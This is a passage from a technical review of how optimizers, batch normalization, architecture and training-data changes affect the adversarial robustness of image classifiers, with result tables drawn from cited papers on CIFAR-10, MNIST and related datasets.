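Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam and RMSProp, the common adaptive optimizers, also divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared the three optimizers on seven image datasets. They chose each learning rate by validation accuracy, used no weight decay, and tested the networks with attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, the developers of AutoAttack. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, on the other datasets in the table. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then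 robust accuracy at the stated change per pixel, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and radius | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.7% / 31.5% | 99.1% / 8.8% | 98.9% / 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 90.2% / 53.9% | 90.7% / 50.6% | 90.5% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 90.2% / 21.3% | 90.7% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 90.2% / 0.9% | 90.7% / 0.2% | 90.5% / 0.3% |
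| Caltech101 (objects), 1/255 | 70.8% / 48.3% | 72.3% / 45.5% | 73.8% / 14.8% |

SGD gave the most robust network in almost every comparison, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same as that of the other optimizers. But on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 4/255, half the usual size, the networks trained with all three optimizers had less than 1% robust accuracy.

The size of SGD's advantage over Adam also depends on the rest of the training recipe. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports 37.9% robust accuracy for SGD and 17.4% for Adam on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, with clean accuracies of 94.5% and 93.9%. The gap in robust accuracy is about 20 points, compared with 3 in the table for the same type of network. The paper's comparison used weight decay and one preset learning rate for each optimizer.

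Adding momentum to SGD, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, can change robustness as much as replacing SGD with Adam. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that momentum raised robust accuracy at perturbation size 1/255 from 47.2% to 56.4%, while replacing SGD with Adam lowered it to 39.4%. On Caltech101, momentum lowered it from 48.3% to 44.2%.

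### Why the update rule can matter

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how networks respond to frequencies that matter little for clean accuracy. When they removed some of these frequencies, mostly fine detail, from the training images, test accuracy hardly changed. A network can therefore respond to them in many ways without affecting its clean accuracy, and the optimizer influences which response it learns.

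To analyse this, they compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. In a linear model, the most that a perturbation of a given Euclidean length can change the output is proportional to the length of the weight vector. They proved that, on a three-dimensional artificial dataset, gradient descent ends with shorter weight vectors than sign gradient descent does.

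The same thing happens in a simple classification example. Suppose every input is a multiple of one vector *u* with 100 entries, the first equal to 10 and the rest to 0.1, and the class is the sign of the multiple. Every gradient then points along *u*. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches weights proportional to *u*, and sign descent reaches 100 equal weights. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, uses the first entry alone. All three classify perfectly, but the smallest change that brings *u* to the boundary differs:

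| Training rule | Euclidean length | Largest change to any entry | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 10.0 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Sign descent | 2.0 | 0.2 | 19.9 |
| Coordinate descent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Sign descent gives the most fragile classifier under the two usual ways of measuring an attack but the most robust one against an attacker whose total change is limited, so a ranking of optimizers by robustness applies only to the norm in which the attack was measured. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) analyses another learning problem, which Ashia Wilson and co-workers constructed in 2017 to compare how well optimizers generalize. It shows that SGD's solution to that problem is more robust than the adaptive methods' solution against both Euclidean and per-pixel attacks.

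*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this reasoning from linear classifiers to homogeneous networks. Each of the three rules is a form of steepest descent, meaning it takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given size in a particular norm. The paper proves that the limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the margin problem in the same norm, which generalizes Lyu and Li's theorem for the Euclidean norm. In a linear model, a large margin in one norm guarantees a large distance to the boundary in a matching norm, as the table shows, but a ReLU network has no such exact match.

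### Training long after the training error reaches zero

Since margins keep growing after a network has fitted its training data, longer training might make it more robust. For a two-layer ReLU network, moving the input by one unit changes the output by at most half the sum of the squared weights. An example with an output of 1 is therefore at least

$$\frac{2}{\text{sum of squared weights}}$$

away from the boundary. Longer training tends to increase this guaranteed distance, because it raises the output relative to the size of the weights.

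But a network with a larger guarantee is not necessarily more robust. In the example with 100 clusters, the averaging network has a guaranteed distance of 7.1 and a true distance of 10. The network with one thresholded neuron per cluster has a guaranteed distance of only 0.03, but its true distance is 71.

The margin can also grow very slowly. *Flavors of Margin* reports that, on pairs of MNIST digits, the margins of two-layer networks began to rise once training accuracy reached 100%. Adam first increased the margin that sign descent favours. It started to increase the Euclidean margin only when the loss fell below about 10<sup>−7</sup>, long after test accuracy had stopped changing. An ordinary training run would probably end before then. These experiments measured margins, not robust accuracy.

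Continuing adversarial training for longer often reduces robustness on new images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 100 epochs. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 44.1% at the best checkpoint, chosen on a validation subset, to 37.2% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.5%.

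### Sharpness-aware minimization

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds the weight change of length ρ that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, except that SAM perturbs the weights instead of the input. In a linear model with score *w* · *x*, a change δ to the weights shifts the score by δ · *x*, and a change δ to the input shifts it by *w* · δ.

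*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* compares the methods on a PreActResNet18, using AutoAttack with a Euclidean radius of 32/255, or about 0.125.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
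| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 0.5 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Training with SAM raised robust accuracy by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100 without reducing clean accuracy, a large effect for a change of optimizer. But these gains were measured at a perturbation radius only a quarter of the 0.5 often used for CIFAR-10, and they disappear as the radius grows. At 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 0.7% robust accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.6% for one trained with SAM.

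There are two explanations for the gain at small radii. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* argues that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, and proves this for a simple model with one robust feature and many weak ones. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by η/(η − ε), where η is the strength of each weak feature and ε is the attacker's radius. With ε at half of η, the weight doubles. For SAM with a small weight change ε, the multiplier is about

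$$1+\tfrac23\,\varepsilon^2 ,$$

which is only 1.007 for ε = 0.1. The theorem gets the direction right, but this is a very small effect to set against a gain of 20 points.

Crawford and colleagues argue instead that SAM removes adversarial bugs and leaves predictive features as fragile as before. They found that the loss has sharper minima around bugs than around ordinary adversarial examples, and SAM penalizes sharpness. On SVHN, the per-pixel change needed to alter predictive features was slightly smaller with SAM (0.019) than without it (0.021). This account fits better because it also explains why the gain disappears at larger radii.

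### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and makes each step about equally large in every direction the gradient covers. If the gradient is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves 100 times farther in the first, while Muon moves about equally far in both.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that Muon is biased towards a large margin measured with spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. The result may not describe Muon as people use it, because practical versions approximate the adjustment with a fixed number of iterations. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that this can lead to solutions that maximize neither the spectral nor the Euclidean margin.

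Whether Muon's more even learning helps depends on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on MNIST digits with an added pixel that predicted the label in training but was misleading at test time. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both. The experiment tested misleading clues, not small perturbations.

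Yan and colleagues tested Muon in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, noting that its effect on adversarial robustness had not been explored. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255, both for the best checkpoint. Both wide ResNets have 34 layers, and the larger is twice as wide as the smaller. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

| Network | Weights (millions) | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
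|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11.2 | 78.6% / 45.8% | 65.2% / 39.6% | 78.0% / 43.9% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 48.2 | 80.0% / 44.1% | 69.9% / 42.5% | 83.2% / 46.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 192.9 | 76.0% / 41.1% | 73.4% / 42.6% | 82.1% / 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 85.7 | 64.7% / 31.0% | 17.9% / 12.1% | 60.7% / 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 303.1 | 70.2% / 34.3% | 17.0% / 12.9% | 60.4% / 31.8% |

Muon beat SGD by 3 to 5 points on the wide ResNets but did worse than SGD elsewhere. AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, failed to train the transformers properly, which mostly explains its low figures there. In a pilot on ImageNet, SGD reached 22.2% robust accuracy against per-pixel attacks, Muon 19.0% and AdamW 7.6%, but Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning at that scale.

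Yan and colleagues' theory also explains little of the difference. They prove that Muon keeps each layer's spectral norm below about 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, unless the norm starts higher. With their λ of 0.0005, that limit is 2,000 per layer, so two layers together could magnify a perturbation up to four million times. They describe the result as a structural property, not a tight guarantee.

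The comparison also can't show whether Muon would make a network more or less fragile under standard training, because adversarial training already penalizes fragility.

### Width and depth

In Yan and colleagues' table, the largest ResNet has 17 times as many weights as the smallest. As the network grows, robust accuracy falls from 45.8% to 41.1% with SGD but rises from 43.9% to 46.6% with Muon, so testing only one optimizer would lead to the wrong general conclusion about size. However, all the ResNets used the same recipe and learning rate, and the large ones may have needed different settings.

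Under standard training, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* reports 31.7% robust accuracy for a PreActResNet18 and 39.6% for a wider, 28-layer ResNet, measured with AutoAttack at a very small radius. Their clean accuracies were 94.5% and 95.2%, so higher clean accuracy does not fully explain the eight-point gain in robustness. Width had almost no effect in Vardi and co-workers' experiments on random data, and neither width nor depth helped noticeably on Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces. None of these results suggests that standard training becomes robust once the network is large enough.

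### The same functions, written differently

An architecture can affect robustness without changing what a network is able to compute. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compares an ordinary linear classifier, with weights *w*, to one that writes each weight as a difference of two squares:

$$w_i=a_i^2-b_i^2 .$$

Both architectures can represent every linear classifier, but gradient descent favours solutions with a small sum of squared trainable parameters. A weight *w*<sub>i</sub> adds *w*<sub>i</sub>² to this sum in the first architecture and at least |*w*<sub>i</sub>| in the second. Ten weights of 0.1 add 0.1 in the first and at least 1 in the second, while a single weight of 1 adds 1 in the first and at least 1 in the second. The second architecture therefore tends towards classifiers that use few inputs.

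Whether that helps depends on the data. For adversarial training with per-pixel attacks, the paper bounds a classifier's error on new examples. If the true rule uses only 4 of 10,000 inputs and the examples have many large entries, the bound for the second architecture is about 16 times smaller than for the ordinary classifier, ignoring constant factors. If the true rule uses all the inputs and each example has only 4 large entries, the ordinary classifier has the better bound. The paper also proves that the learner's preference matters less as the training attack gets stronger. At the largest attack radius the data allow, every such learner reaches the same classifier.

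### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each internal signal to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples. Ma and colleagues switched it off in their main comparison, then repeated the training with it on and everything else the same.

| PreActResNet18 trained with SGD | Clean | Noise, variance 0.005 per pixel | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without | 90.2% | 74.1% | 53.9% | 21.3% |
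| CIFAR-10, with | 92.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100, without | 59.8% | 46.3% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100, with | 72.2% | 26.1% | 21.3% | 4.8% |

On CIFAR-10, batch normalization improved clean accuracy by 2 points and reduced robust accuracy at both radii. Ma and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Benz and co-workers. Batch normalization also widened the gap in robust accuracy between SGD and Adam at 1/255 from about 3 points to 11, so the effects of the optimizer and the architecture are not additive.

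The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret because clean accuracy rose by 12 points with batch normalization. At 1/255 the network with batch normalization looks more robust, with 21.3% accuracy compared with 18.8% for the network without it. But it keeps only 29% of its clean accuracy under that attack, while the other network keeps 31%. Ma and colleagues kept the same learning rates when they added batch normalization, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

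Batch normalization can't be the origin of adversarial fragility, because networks without it are still fragile. On CIFAR-10, they lose more than three-quarters of their accuracy to adversarial changes of 2/255.

### Convolution and vision transformers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, which makes it respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. A calculation with linear classifiers shows how this could reduce robustness. Suppose there are only two training images, one per class, with 1,024 pixels each, and they differ by 1 in each of 16 pixels. The best linear boundary lies halfway between them, at a Euclidean distance of 2 from each. A linear classifier whose score never changes when an image shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it sees only total brightness. Its boundary is at most

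$$\frac{16}{2\sqrt{1024}}=0.25$$

from each image, eight times closer. Real convolutional networks are nonlinear and only roughly shift-invariant, so they don't have to pay this price. But it may help explain why Richardson and Weiss's convolutional network was fragile even when the task was to tell noisy copies of two photographs apart.

Vision transformers have much less of this built-in assumption, so comparing them with convolutional networks could test the idea, but the available comparisons don't train the two equally well. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, a standard transformer had 69.2% clean and 21.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.5% and 31.7% for the PreActResNet18. Robust accuracy was 31% of clean accuracy for the transformer and 34% for the ResNet, so most of the difference in robustness reflects the difference in clean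 accuracy. In the adversarial training experiments of Yan and colleagues, the transformers were again much less accurate, and their initial learning rate was 1,000 times smaller. Ma and colleagues point out that transformers trained from scratch generalize poorly on small datasets.

Ma and colleagues avoided that problem by starting with a ViT-B/16 already trained on ImageNet and training only its final layers on Imagenette. The table compares this model with a PreActResNet18 trained from scratch, both using SGD.

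| Network | Clean | Noise, variance 0.1 per pixel | Attack, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Attack, 1/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 89.4% | 50.2% | 70.7% | 47.2% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 99.2% | 91.3% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

The transformer was trained on far more images, so this comparison isn't a fair test of architecture. It does show that robustness to noise can be misleading, because the transformer did much better under heavy noise but had almost no robustness to an adversarial attack.

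As in the example with 100 clusters, random changes mostly cancel, while an attacker's changes add up. On CIFAR-10, noise with variance 0.007 per pixel has a typical length of 4.6. The SGD network without batch normalization was 68.7% accurate under that noise and 16.3% accurate under attacks of length 0.3, about one-fifteenth as long.

### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame fragile internal representations on end-to-end training, in which the error at the output adjusts every layer together. Their alternative trains each layer in turn and then freezes it. The loss for a layer combines ordinary classification, through a fixed random output layer, with a penalty

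$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| ,$$

where *d*<sub>F</sub> is the total squared distance between examples of different classes, *d*<sub>B</sub> is the total for examples of the same class, and α is a target ratio. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10. It reached similar clean accuracy to an end-to-end network and lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger, especially when they read the answer from deeper layers.

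The experiment changed both the loss and the training procedure, so it doesn't show that end-to-end training causes the fragility. Training a network end to end with the same distance penalty, or layer by layer with only the classification loss, would help separate the two effects.

The main tests also used only random noise and a single-step gradient attack, which can badly overestimate robustness. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* reports that an SGD network on CIFAR-10 had 63.4% robust accuracy at 1/255 under a single-step attack and 37.9% under ten steps. With a weak form of SAM (ρ = 0.1), the figures were 63.3% and 46.2%, so the difference between the two optimizers appeared only under the ten-step attack. Ren and colleagues' networks also use the tanh activation, which flattens for large inputs and can leave gradients too small to guide an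 attack. Treating their result as a gain in robustness would first require testing the networks with a strong attack that doesn't rely on gradients.

### What the size of the effects implies

Only comparisons within one experiment are reliable, because differences between experiments are often larger than the effects they measure. Four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD had robust accuracies of 37.9%, 48.6%, 53.9% and 66.5% at a perturbation size of 1/255, although the experiments differed only in details such as the attack, network size, batch normalization and image augmentation. The highest figure comes from Crawford and colleagues, whose attack had to make the network predict a chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

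Robust accuracy at one small radius can also exaggerate the effect of a change, because accuracy falls steeply there. The radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50% is a more stable measure. The table gives estimates of this radius for CIFAR-10, linearly interpolated from the nearest measurements by either Ma and colleagues (top two rows) or Crawford and colleagues (bottom two).

| Change of learner | Radius before | Radius after | Ratio |
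|---|---|---|---|
| SGD to Adam | 0.158 (Euclidean) | 0.141 | 0.9 |
| Adding batch normalization, with SGD | 0.158 (Euclidean) | 0.140 | 0.9 |
| Standard training to SAM | 1.5/255 per pixel | 1.8/255 | 1.2 |
| Standard to adversarial training | 1.5/255 per pixel | 10/255 | 6.5 |

The optimizer and batch normalization shift the radius by 10% to 20%, while adversarial training multiplies it by more than six. Adam and batch normalization are better described as contributing factors than as the origin of the fragility, because removing the origin should have made the network about as robust as an adversarially trained one. Their importance varies with the dataset. On MNIST, for example, SGD had more than three times Adam's robust accuracy at a change of 0.1 per pixel.

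These small effects don't rule out the learner as a cause. All of these variants of standard training use gradient steps to lower the loss on unmodified images, so they could share the tendency that causes the fragility. Larger departures from standard training have had larger effects on some data, as with the polynomial ReLU on MNIST and RBF support vector machines on synthetic faces. The data view also predicts small effects among the standard variants, because any learner trained only for clean accuracy would use fragile patterns that predict the label.

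## Changing the data while the training method stays fixed

On CIFAR-10, changes to the optimizer or to batch normalization moved the perturbation radius that a network withstands by only 10% to 20%. The opposite experiment keeps the training method fixed and changes the number of training examples, the content of the images, their labels, or the extra patterns planted in them.

### A task that needs exponentially many examples

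In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert construct a family of tasks that are easy to learn accurately but almost impossible to learn robustly. Each input has *d* coordinates. The first *d* − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, so together they form one corner of a cube. A fixed rule φ assigns a class, +1 or −1, to every corner, and the last coordinate is that class times a small number δ.

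An accurate classifier only has to read the sign of the last coordinate. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It rounds the first *d* − 1 coordinates to the nearest ±1 and looks up the class of that corner, so it withstands any change shorter than 1. But an attacker with a radius of δ can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner then has to know φ at that corner. All rules φ are equally likely, so the training examples give no information about the corners they leave out, and on those any learner is right half the time. With *n* training examples, average robust accuracy is therefore at most

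$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^{d}} .$$

CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 examples. With that many, 23 coordinates are enough to keep every learning algorithm below 51%, because the cube then has about 4.2 million corners and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them.

This is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. This task has 2 to the power of 4.2 million possible rules, so the logarithm is in the millions. The failure can be attributed to the learner only if we expect it to favour the right rule before seeing the data.

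Photographs are surely more regular than a random rule on a cube, so the theorem shows only what can happen. Prach and Lampert roughly estimate that a learner copying the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10<sup>31</sup> images to have one within a distance of about 1 of a new image. They base this on how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as more CIFAR-10 images are added.

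### More examples of ordinary images

They then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with proportionally more epochs on the smaller ones to keep the amount of computation the same. All the networks in this experiment were built to be robust. Most were 1-Lipschitz, meaning their output can never change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, this guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. The others used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

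Doubling the number of images raised certified robust accuracy by about five points at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). More training on the same images helped much less. MNIST and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, with accuracy curves that flatten near chance and near 100%. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a 1-Lipschitz network reached about 62%. The best 1-Lipschitz model that Prach and Lampert cite, which was also trained on a million generated images, reached 78.1%.

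A 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 epochs without image augmentation reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, so a shortage of data is an obstacle for this kind of learner.

These runs don't show that standard training would become robust with more data, and other results suggest that it wouldn't. Richardson and Weiss saw no noticeable gain when they increased their synthetic training set to a million images. Li and colleagues, who proved the feature-averaging theorem, varied the number of examples in their simulation from 1,000 to 50,000, and the neurons still averaged the cluster centres. More data seems to help training methods already designed to find a robust solution.

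### Faint directions in CIFAR-10

In the cube task, the last coordinate is a faint signal that predicts the label perfectly. To look for something similar in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert computed its principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of the 3,072 components from the training and test images and trained two networks on what was left. One was a standard convolutional network with standard training, and the other was a 1-Lipschitz network trained for robustness.

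| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3072 account for only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone classified about 85% of test images correctly. With the same components, the 1-Lipschitz network reached a certified accuracy of 9% even on its training images, which is no better than guessing. The last 1,024 components account for 0.02% of the variance, and the standard network still reached 39% accuracy with them.

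This is more specific evidence than the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues provides, because it identifies which part of the image space contains useful fragile signals. It also avoids the loophole that Goh found in the definition of a non-robust feature, because these components contain no robust features for a network trained on them to use.

But in the table, a standard network reached 91% without these directions, so it hardly needs them. Certified accuracy was measured only for the 1-Lipschitz network, so we don't know whether a standard network trained on the first 512 components is any less fragile. Measuring that would directly test whether the faint directions cause the fragility.

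Another of their experiments suggests that robustness depends on the learning algorithm. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on the same images for either clean accuracy or certified accuracy by changing a single parameter of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% and 61.7%.

### Learning a dataset that makes standard training robust

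Instead of adding images, one can rewrite the existing ones. The robust-filter set of Ilyas and colleagues does this with the help of a robust network. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, treat the training images themselves as adjustable numbers. Starting from the original images, they repeat three steps:

1. Take a training step on the current version of the dataset.
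2. Attack the original images with the resulting network as the target.
3. Adjust the pixels of the dataset so that a network trained on it would have a lower loss on the attacked images.

Wu and colleagues analyse the method on a simple distribution. One strong feature agrees with the label *y* with probability *p*, and each of *d* weak features is Gaussian with mean μ*y* and standard deviation 1. With *d* = 10,000 and μ = 0.04, the sum of the weak features has mean 400*y* and standard deviation 100, so it gives the right class more than 99.9% of the time. A linear SVM relies mostly on that sum, and an attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse the mean of every weak feature. They show that this attack reduces the SVM's accuracy from over 99% to below 0.2%, provided *p* is at most 97.5%.

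The best dataset for robustness keeps the strong feature and sets every weak feature to the constant 1. The same SVM, trained on these data, ignores the constant features. It classifies correctly with probability *p*, both on clean inputs and under any attack that changes each feature by less than 1. Removing the information in the weak features lowers clean accuracy by a few points.

A ResNet-18 was first trained on the original CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned by standard training on each of several altered datasets. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and clean accuracy from the runs at 2/255.

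| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.2% | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| Robust-filter set of Ilyas and colleagues | 77.5% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial examples of a standard network | 84.7% | 48.2% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial examples of a robust network | 86.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned dataset | 87.2% | 54.7% | 26.8% |

Training on a learned dataset with a tenth as many images gave 37.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, six times as much as training on all the original images. The content of the images therefore matters more here than their number. The learned dataset also improved the robustness of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, although it had been fitted to a ResNet-18.

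The learned dataset roughly doubles the radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, from about 1/255 to a little over 2/255 by linear interpolation. Crawford and colleagues measured a more than sixfold increase in this radius from adversarial training.

### Why a robust network's adversarial examples teach so little

Adversarial examples of a standard network are much better training data than those of a robust one. Wu and colleagues use a drawing of two classes in the plane to explain why the robust network's examples fail. The attack moves the points of each class towards the robust boundary, and a new classifier fitted to the moved points ends up with a fragile boundary.

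In the two-feature example of Ilyas and colleagues, standard training gives the robust feature 1 a weight of 4 and the fragile feature 2 a weight of 250. Suppose an attacker moves every training point by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 without changing its label.

- Against a robust classifier that uses only feature 1, the best attack lowers the mean of feature 1 from 1 to 0.9. Feature 2 is untouched. A new classifier trained on these points has weights of 3.6 and 250, so it relies on the fragile feature slightly more than before.
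- Against the standard classifier, the attack goes almost entirely into feature 2 and cancels its mean. The new weights are 3.99 and 0.03, which is nearly the robust solution.

An attack removes the features the attacked network relies on. If that network is robust, the new dataset has weaker robust features and the same fragile ones.

The second case works only because the attack has the right size. With an attack distance of 0.12, the mean of feature 2 changes sign, its new weight is about −50, and the new classifier gets only about a third of ordinary inputs right. Adversarial training avoids this problem by attacking the current network at every step, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

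### Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, also optimized a dataset directly, but with a kernel method instead of a network. Kernel regression uses an exact formula to predict a new image's label from its similarity to the training images. Their similarity measure describes infinitely wide networks. Because the formula is exact, they could compute how each training pixel affects the loss on attacked images and adjust the pixels accordingly. They optimized 40,000 images and their labels this way.

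Kernel regression on the original MNIST images had 98.46% clean accuracy and 0.07% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. On the optimized images, it had 97.67% clean and 42.94% robust accuracy. Ordinary networks trained on the optimized sets appeared even more robust, sometimes more so than adversarially trained ones, until Tsilivis and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

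| Training | Network | Clean | 20-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, optimized images | Small convolutional | 72.1% | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, optimized images | VGG11 | 74.9% | 53.2% | 0.3% |
| Standard, robust-filter images | Small convolutional | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust-filter images | VGG11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, original images | Small convolutional | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |
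| Adversarial, original images | VGG11 | 69.7% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The networks had become extremely confident on nearly every test image. On correctly classified images, the loss and its gradient shrank almost to zero, so a gradient attack had no direction to follow. This explanation fits the results for the small network trained on the optimized images, whose accuracy under the gradient attack began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero. By contrast, the adversarially trained network's confidence was lower than its accuracy, and its loss fell on all images together. Researchers had previously seen vanishing gradients mostly when a defence added random or non-differentiable steps to a network, but here only the training data had changed.

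Tsilivis and colleagues write that the result refutes a long-standing claim that standard training on a suitable dataset gives robustness, but this is too strong for small perturbations. At 2/255, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.4% for the robust-filter set and 54.7% for the learned dataset. The gains from changing only the images therefore hold up to about half the usual radius. At 8/255, none of the gains that have been tested with AutoAttack remain.

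Even the real gains cannot be credited to the data alone, because attacks on a classifier helped shape the learned datasets, as they did the robust-filter set. Part of the work of adversarial training was therefore done in making the images, before standard training began.

### Finer labels

Li and colleagues changed the labels, which requires no attack. They kept the clustered inputs on which gradient descent learns a fragile averaging network, but labeled each example with its cluster instead of its class. The network then has *k* outputs, one per cluster, and each output has a few ReLU neurons of its own. After training, they add up the probabilities of the clusters in each class and pick the class with the larger sum.

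They proved that, under the same conditions as their averaging theorem, every neuron now aligns with the centre of its own cluster. Clean accuracy stays close to 100%, and the classifier withstands perturbations of length proportional to √*d*, the best possible up to a constant factor.

In the example with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the attacker had to move the input a distance of 10 against averaging and only 14 against one neuron per cluster without a threshold. Converting the outputs to probabilities raises this distance to √(d/2), or about 71, which is the limit for any classifier. Once the outputs are large, almost all of the probability goes to the cluster with the highest output, so the attacker has to raise one opposing cluster's output above that of the true cluster.

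Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that predicts every cluster correctly with almost no loss, so the finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. In this network, the neuron for each cluster points towards its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. In the 100-cluster example, a change of length 19 is enough to fool it. The robust result therefore depends on gradient descent learning the specialized network instead, which the proof shows it does. The same tendency of gradient descent produces fragility with two labels and robustness with *k* labels.

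A simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions compared training on finer labels with adversarial training on the two original labels. Adversarial training worked best at a Euclidean radius of 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39 for these data. It also made the neurons specialize, but less than finer labels did, and the network was slightly less robust.

Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks from scratch to separate odd from even digits on MNIST, and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five. They trained one network on only the two labels. They trained the other on all ten, then combined its ten outputs into two. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to both Euclidean and per-pixel attacks on both datasets. However, they tested only with a gradient attack, and the results with optimized images show that such a gain needs checking with AutoAttack. Even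 with all ten labels, a network trained on CIFAR-10 is still fragile, with 6.3% robust accuracy at 2/255.

The clustered data show most clearly that a remedy does not identify a cause. Replacing the two labels with *k* labels makes the network robust without changing gradient descent or the ReLU, but so does replacing the ReLU with the polynomial ReLU and keeping the two labels. Each result shows only that changing that part is enough. Similarly, finding a dataset that makes standard training robust leaves open how a different learner would have done on the original data.

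### Planting patterns in the images

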